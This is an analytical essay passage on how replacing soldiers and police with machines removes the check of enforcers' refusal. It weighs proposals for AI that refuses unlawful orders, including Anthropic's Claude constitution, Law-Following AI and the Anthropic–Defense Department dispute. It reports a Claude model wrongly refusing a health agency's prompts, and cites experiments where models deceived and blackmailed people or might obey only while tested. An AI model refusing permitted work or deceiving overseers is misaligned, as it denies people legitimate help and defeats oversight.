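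Enforcers also restrain a ruler because they have families. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its security forces. Rulers have long tried to get around this restraint by using troops from another region or ethnic group. Machines have no families or home region, so the restraint does not apply to them.

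Tokson's claim that automated systems "will do as ordered" is too strong, because their obedience depends on how people build them, and some researchers want to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. He is right that a machine will not refuse out of pity or embarrassment unless somebody deliberately builds in something with the same effect.

### An illustration with twenty units

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose a ruler orders 20 units to put down a protest and needs at least 18 to obey. Each human unit obeys with a probability of 0.7, whatever the others do. Three refusals are enough to defeat the order, and on average six units would refuse. The order therefore succeeds only about 4 per cent of the time, even though each unit is more likely to obey than to refuse.

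Now suppose that machines which always obey replace ten of the units. The ruler needs 8 of the 10 remaining human units to obey, and the order succeeds about 38 per cent of the time. With 18 machines, the order always succeeds, whatever the two remaining human units do.

| Automated units | Human units that must obey | Success if units decide independently | Success if refusal spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
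| 0 | 18 of 20 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 13 of 15 | 13% | 1% |
| 10 | 8 of 10 | 38% | 9% |
| 15 | 3 of 5 | 84% | 49% |
| 18 | none | 100% | 100% |

Real soldiers watch one another, so one refusal can lead to more. In the last column, the human units decide in turn, and after the first refusal each remaining human unit obeys with a probability of 0.3. This lowers a half-automated force's chance of success from 38 to 9 per cent. Refusal cannot spread to machines, however, so contagion makes no difference once the ruler has 18 of them.

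Obedience can spread too. If every human unit copies the first, the order succeeds 70 per cent of the time even with no machines, and replacing ten units with machines would not change that. This is one reason rulers work hard to convince each officer that all the others will obey.

Machines can also fail. Suppose a ruler needs at least 18 of his 20 machines to work. If each breaks down one time in ten, independently of the others, he succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. If they all run the same software and fail together one time in ten, he succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Shared software gives him better odds in this example, but a single fault could leave him with no force at all.

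The result depends heavily on how many units the ruler needs. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out. If this ruler needed only 10 of his 20 units, 10 machines would be enough. A government could therefore stop depending on its soldiers' judgement long before it had automated the whole army.

### Workers and taxpayers

A ruler who could put down any revolt might still need his subjects to work. Strikes and boycotts helped end white rule in South Africa because the country could not run without the people who took part in them.

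Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. A state has a reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to extend political rights if it needs willing soldiers. If AI did most of the work, it would also generate much of the tax revenue, and these reasons would weaken. In an essay on drones, Kingston (2025) mentions China's "dark factories", which are so fully automated that nobody needs to turn on the lights and there is nobody to go on strike. Kingston concludes that people could lose the power to make guns as well as to hold them.

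The usual comparison is with *rentier states*, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens. The comparison supports the narrower claim that a government that does not need its people's taxes can mostly choose whether to ignore its people or buy their goodwill.

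Generous payments would therefore not solve the problem. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, if people come to depend on the state for a share of the wealth that AI produces, the state gains leverage over them. Taxpayers can threaten to withhold money from the government, but people who live on government payments have to worry about losing their income. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the rich minority had to offer votes because the poor would not trust a promise of money. People with no means of threatening their rulers might have to accept such a promise anyway.

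### What governments had deployed by late 2026

By late 2026, armed forces were replacing some soldiers with machines, while police mostly used machines to watch and warn people.

Under *remote control*, a person directs the machine from somewhere else. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near Lyptsi with armed ground robots and aerial drones. Soldiers piloted the machines, but no Ukrainian was on the battlefield, according to *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026). *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes operators who used three aerial drones and two ground vehicles to kill a five-man Russian squad hiding in buildings north of Dobropillya.

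Such operators are still enforcers who can refuse an order. But they are in less danger than a soldier at a barricade, and protesters cannot confront them face to face and try to shame them.

Under *partial autonomy*, the machine does some of the tasks itself. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that Russia and Ukraine both have drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and steer themselves to the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes human oversight as still critical when Ukrainian forces decide whether to attack.

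Police robots with partial autonomy do much less. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes 15 robots that have worked at road junctions in Hangzhou since May. They move between set positions without remote control and warn cyclists who aren't wearing helmets, but they carry no guns and cannot arrest anyone. Their manufacturer says nearly 50 are at work in about eight Chinese cities and expects close to 200 by the end of the year. Popa (2026) writes in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that enforcement in Hangzhou remains the job of human officers.

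Some Chinese police robots go further. Tokson describes some that recognise wanted people and follow them until officers arrive, and others that knock suspects over or fire nets at them. The American ones he mentions, such as New York's robot dogs, mainly carry cameras and sensors. Elsewhere the technology is less advanced. iProfesional's *Evalúan el uso de robots cuadrúpedos y humanoides en la policía* (2026) reports that an Argentine police centre tested two Chinese robots and found them unready to patrol public streets, because they could do little beyond basic routines and factory-programmed movements. CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026) reports that Singapore hopes to have humanoid robots helping with dangerous police work and prison duties by 2028.

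Under *full autonomy*, a machine chooses and attacks targets with no human decision. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test of fully autonomous drones two years earlier (New Scientist, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Ukrainian forces sent ten small drones towards the front near Bakhmut, instructed to destroy everything they met, and they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the test a one-off. Severini reports that both sides have fielded fully autonomous drones, though McAuliffe says that they do not yet dominate the battlefield.

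Ukraine's use of ground robots is growing quickly. The robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including supply runs, evacuations and attacks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. But when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines that autumn without soldiers, Russian drones defeated them, Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

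Fighting an invading army is different from governing a city, where police have to tell a demonstrator from someone on her way to work. This difference protects people only if their government cares about telling the two apart. Ukraine's reasons for automating include a shortage of willing soldiers. Its defence minister disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation, according to The Cipher Brief. Ukraine is defending itself and has good reason to spare its soldiers, but machines could also make up for a shortage of willing people under a government that people were right to refuse to serve.

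### Whether a ruler could do without the public

Severini and Kingston both connect political power with the kind of army a state needs. When wars depended on a few expensive armoured horsemen, as in medieval Europe, a small elite ruled. Mass armies needed ordinary men, who could then demand something in return. Robots may shift power back towards the few. In a 2026 debate about drones and democracy, sceptics noted that foot soldiers with longbows, pikes and guns were beating mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before most of Europe became democratic.

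The sceptics' example shows that mass armies do not produce democracy on their own, so it is less certain that democracy will disappear with them. But elections may lose one of their advantages. An election shows the losing side roughly how many people it would have to fight, which gives it a reason to accept defeat peacefully. If victory in a civil war depends on machines, a party that has lost the vote but controls the machines has less reason to give way.

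A stronger objection is that a ruler who wins in battle may still be unable to govern. The United States had much better weapons than the Taliban for twenty years and still lost Afghanistan. Robots that can destroy an army cannot make people regard a government as legitimate, and a modern economy does not work well if people refuse to cooperate.

Those who fear automation reply that a ruler may not need a modern economy full of people. If his income comes from mines and automated factories, he only has to control those places. The sceptics answer that hostile neighbours could still sabotage the mines and factories, which no number of robots could protect unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby.

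This exception is the most worrying part of the exchange. The objection about cooperation holds only while the ruler needs people. The objection about sabotage still applies when he doesn't, since people he has no use for can still be dangerous to him, but it gives them much less protection. Locke's farmer kept his animals from hurting one another because he profited from their work, and he would have had no such reason to protect animals that only damaged his fences.

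### The people behind the machines

Machines need people to design, repair and command them. *‘Evolution, not revolution’* (Alvaro, 2026) summarises a study of the war in Ukraine by Oleksandra Molloy, who found that human judgement and technical skill are still central to military success with drones. Hume's point that the sultan depended on the good opinion of his mamalukes therefore still applies, though the ruler now depends on the good opinion of engineers.

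Severini thinks power is moving from citizens to the firms that make the machines. These firms sometimes refuse to work for a government. Google left Project Maven, an American military AI programme, in 2018 after its employees protested. But Palantir, another technology company, took over much of the work, just as another commander led the 38th Group Army into Beijing after Xu Qinxian refused to. Severini doubts that the state could solve this problem by nationalising a firm, because the staff who made it valuable might leave.

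This gives engineers and executives some of the power that soldiers had in Leipzig, but there are far fewer of them, and they have less in common with a crowd in the street. They also keep this power only while they are needed. Forethought expects that sufficiently advanced AI could do the technical work too, and a ruler with such AI could eventually replace even the people who had helped him.

Forethought proposes ways to keep rulers dependent on several people. It recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military machines to seize power, that orders should pass through several officers or need the approval of several officials, and that governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier. In the example of the twenty units, this would again place someone who can refuse orders between the ruler and each group of machines. Forethought admits that a powerful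 leader could remove many of these safeguards. They are easiest to defend while the leader still needs the people who would object.

### Rivals, heirs and armed rebels

Even a ruler who needed no workers or soldiers would have rivals and grow old, and somebody would have to inherit his machines. He might also hear only good news, since people who depend on him completely have little reason to tell him anything else. Participants in the 2026 debate thought such weaknesses have always brought down highly centralised governments and would continue to. Forethought is less confident, and warns that rulers might use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

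These weaknesses do not depend on the ruler needing the public, so they would remain in a fully automated state. Succession limits how long a particular tyrant lasts, but his fall may do little for his subjects. A rival who takes over the machines needs the public no more than his predecessor did, and he will seek its support only if it still has something to offer him.

Cheap drones could also make revolt easier. Ukraine has used them to hold off a much larger army, and hobbyists and farmers own similar machines. Kingston wants Britain to teach its people to understand and build robots, with a drone literacy programme run by the BBC. He calls this a "levée en drone", after the *levée en masse*, revolutionary France's mass conscription. His main concern is national defence, but he also thinks a technically skilled population could resist losing power at home.

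The proposal has the advantage of requiring only that people can resist the ruler, not that he needs them. It is still a weak basis for a right of resistance. Ukraine's drones come from an organised, government-backed war industry, whereas rebels would have to find parts and train in secret under the same surveillance that makes ordinary protest difficult. Widely available weapons would also help factions that wanted to impose their own tyranny.

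Automation would also weaken the case for peaceful protest, which succeeds partly because soldiers defect. Machines will not change sides for a peaceful movement or an armed one, so peaceful protesters would lose one of their main advantages, but armed rebels would be no more likely to win. As long as the ruler of the twenty units has fewer than 18 machines, protesters can still defeat his order by persuading enough of his remaining soldiers to refuse it.

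## Proposals for machines that refuse unlawful orders

On 29 October 1956, just before invading the Sinai peninsula, Israel declared a curfew on Arab villages inside its borders. Many people from Kafr Qasim were out in their fields and never heard about it. Border policemen shot them as they came home, killing 49 people by one common count. JTA's *Eight Israeli Policemen Convicted for Killing of Kafr Kassem Arabs*, a news report from the trial, says that Major Shmuel Malinki had told his men to enforce the curfew "without mercy".

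In 1958 a military court convicted eight of the policemen of murder and acquitted three. The eight had acted on orders, which soldiers are normally supposed to obey. But the presiding judge, Benjamin Halevi, ruled that a soldier must disobey an order that is *manifestly unlawful*. In Al-Monitor's (2016) translation, the illegality must "wave like a black flag over the given order". Time reported sentences of seven to 17 years. Mainly because none of the eight had initiated the order, the court did not impose life sentences. According to *Black flag at a crossroads*, the trial established the doctrine in Israeli military law.

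Under Halevi's rule, a soldier may obey a merely doubtful order and let the courts deal with it later, so the rule does not make every private a judge of his government. But the rule is easy to get around, because a ruler who divides a crime into enough small tasks may never have to give anyone a plainly criminal order. The order that Xu Qinxian resisted was not plainly criminal. It was only to bring his troops into Beijing, and the order to open fire came later.

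An AI model would be easier to deceive about an unlawful order than a soldier. A soldier in a square can see whom he is about to shoot, but a model asked for the addresses of people on a list can't tell whether they are bombers or trade unionists. It has to rely on what its user says about them, which may be a lie.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic, an American AI company, trains its model Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) share the worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal has restrained rulers, and they want Claude's refusal to provide the same restraint. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, quotes the central passage: "Just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", Claude should refuse to help concentrate power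 illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

Claude has to make the first judgement about what is illegitimate. Anthropic gives it three questions. Did the power come from a process that people widely accept as fair, or from fraud, coercion or evasion of the constitution? Can courts, voters or anyone else still check that power? Are the people involved acting openly? Anthropic also absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize total control of a society, but it intends this ban for flagrant cases, a threshold close to Halevi's, and leaves the rest to Claude's judgement.

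Anthropic lets Claude refuse a task as a conscientious objector would, but does not let it resist by lying, sabotaging the work, or trying to stop people from shutting it down or retraining it. This is a sensible precaution while nobody can be sure that a model's judgement is sound, but it also means that whoever controls Claude's training can train it to stop refusing.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a different standard. They argue that AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts should refuse illegal acts, even when the person they work for orders them.

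Their argument starts from the law of agency, which lets one person act through another. An accountant who commits fraud for her employer is still liable for it, so an employer who wants a crime done has to find someone willing to take the risk. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes them as saying that the assumption that agents are liable for their own crimes kept employers from "unjustly benefitting by externalizing harms". An AI agent that would break any law on request would let employers benefit in this way. Halevi could send Malinki to prison, but nobody can imprison a program, so its makers have to build in obedience to the law beforehand. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify this obedience before they entrust AI agents with public power.

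The law is a more legitimate basis than a company's document for deciding what machines may do, because legislatures make it, courts interpret it and citizens can read it. But a ruler can sometimes change it. If a frightened parliament voted a dictator full powers, a law-following machine might well obey him, whereas Claude would have to consider whether the vote was free. Anthropic's standard could lead a model to refuse to obey more tyrants, but it depends more on the model's judgement.

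Even following the law can require difficult judgements at short notice. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule against President Yoon's declaration of martial law and remove him from office. A law-following robot at the National Assembly would have had to decide that night whether its orders were lawful.

### Whether models would refuse

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode shows that a model can refuse a government body, but it is not entirely encouraging, because it also shows that a model can do so when nobody wants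 it to and that its developer can then arrange for it to comply.

Askell and colleagues write that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". This is good evidence of Anthropic's aims but weaker evidence of what Claude would do during a coup. *The Law-Following AI Framework* doubts that developers can yet ensure that a model keeps obeying the law. It cites experiments in which capable models deceived and blackmailed people without being told to, and warns that a model might follow the law during tests and stop when oversight weakens. Tests can only simulate a coup, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently in a real one.

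### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That autumn the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept the two against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare.

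Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He accepted that military decisions belong to the Department, not private companies, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

On 24 February the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would either label it a risk to national security or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as dangerous and the second treats it as indispensable. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not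 "in good conscience" agree.

President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. He said the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The Department denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. According to WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

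If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who should decide. They also disagreed about how much the law already forbids, which matters for the two proposals. A law-following model would help with any surveillance that the law did not anticipate, and Amodei thought there was a lot of it.

Claude itself did not refuse anything in this dispute. The two limits were terms in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Department was using the model. The constitution might not have settled the matter either, since Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and admits that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

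Anthropic went to court in two courts because the government had used two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and set aside one of the designations. She also said the Department was free to choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one, under a broader 2018 law.

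According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it could not switch off a model already in use, but the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant sabotage and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

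On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

If the September ruling stands, it could make both proposals hard to carry out in the American military. A company that openly trains a model to refuse certain orders is also building a product that will not perform some functions. A refusal limited to illegal orders might be safe, since no contract can authorise a crime. But the majority, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), referred to functions that the Department "deems contractually authorized and necessary", which leaves the first judgement about those functions to the Department.

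### Whether a ruler could change suppliers

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. By September the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One company's refusal seems to achieve about as much as one general's, since either can be replaced.

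However, a ruler needs longer to replace a supplier than to replace a general. Trump allowed the Department six months to phase out Claude, and a ruler staging a coup would not have that long. If the machines already in service refused an order to arrest the members of parliament, he could not retrain or replace them all the same day. Built-in refusal therefore protects people much better against a sudden seizure of power than against a patient ruler, who can choose obedient machines years in advance. He could even use safety tests to find them. The Department and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model with prompts that resembled real work, and a ruler could use similar tests to learn which models would refuse him.

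If one company's AI refuses a ruler's unlawful orders, he could look for a more obliging company. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's argument suggests that a legislature could partly solve this with a public rule barring agencies from using any supplier's AI agents that would break the law on request. The ruler would then have to repeal the rule or break it, and people might notice either step while they could still act. The rule would not stop a ruler who controlled the legislature or built his own models in secret.

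### A power nobody elected

Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives has some force, whether or not his response was justified. A company that decides which orders a country's machines will refuse helps govern that country. Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research, said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond the limits themselves. But if Michael's account is right, an officer in a crisis might have had to call a company that voters could not dismiss. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects when it keeps control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on.

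The best reply is that a supplier who states its terms openly is not ruling anybody, because the government can buy from another. This was true in 2026, but would stop being true if one company's models were so far ahead that the government could not manage without them.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to help Anthropic itself seize power, but Anthropic wrote that instruction and can rewrite it. thezvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is "at best a second draft". This is reasonable, but it means the instruction lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. An essay in Lawfare asks where a company gets the power to confer constitutional authority, and observes that a constitution normally limits rulers to protect the people they rule.

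Publishing the text helps because outsiders can object if the clause disappears. But to find out whether Anthropic trains Claude to follow the clause, they would need to test the models, including those the public never uses.

### Judging the judges

Hobbes argued that whoever judges the sovereign becomes the new sovereign, and his objection seems to apply to a machine that judges its rulers. A machine that can only refuse orders cannot govern, but it could paralyse a government. A general who gives a lawful order can expect most soldiers to obey even if a few mistakenly think it a crime, because soldiers don't all judge alike. If every unit ran the same model, they might all make that mistake at once and refuse.

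Three judges in Anthropic's case disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". It would be unwise to let a machine settle such questions by refusing to work. The machine could instead use Halevi's threshold, refusing only flagrant crimes and referring doubtful orders to a person who is accountable for the decision.

Several models could also share the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails to recognise one in five unlawful orders and wrongly refuses one in twenty lawful ones. A government could rely on one such model or have four check each order, with each making mistakes independently.

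| Rule | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model decides | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of four can block an order | 0.2% | 19% |
| Two of four must refuse | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Letting any one of the four models block an order stops nearly all unlawful orders but also almost a fifth of lawful ones. Requiring two refusals stops more unlawful orders and fewer lawful ones than relying on a single model, and it prevents any single developer from stopping the government or letting a crime through. The arrangement protects nobody if the ruler chooses all four models, so the legislature and the courts would need to choose some of them.

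The models would also have to make different mistakes, which is hard to achieve when companies train them on much the same text. If all four missed the same unlawful orders, they would be no better than one at stopping a crime. Giving one of the four votes to a human officer might help, because she would probably make different mistakes.
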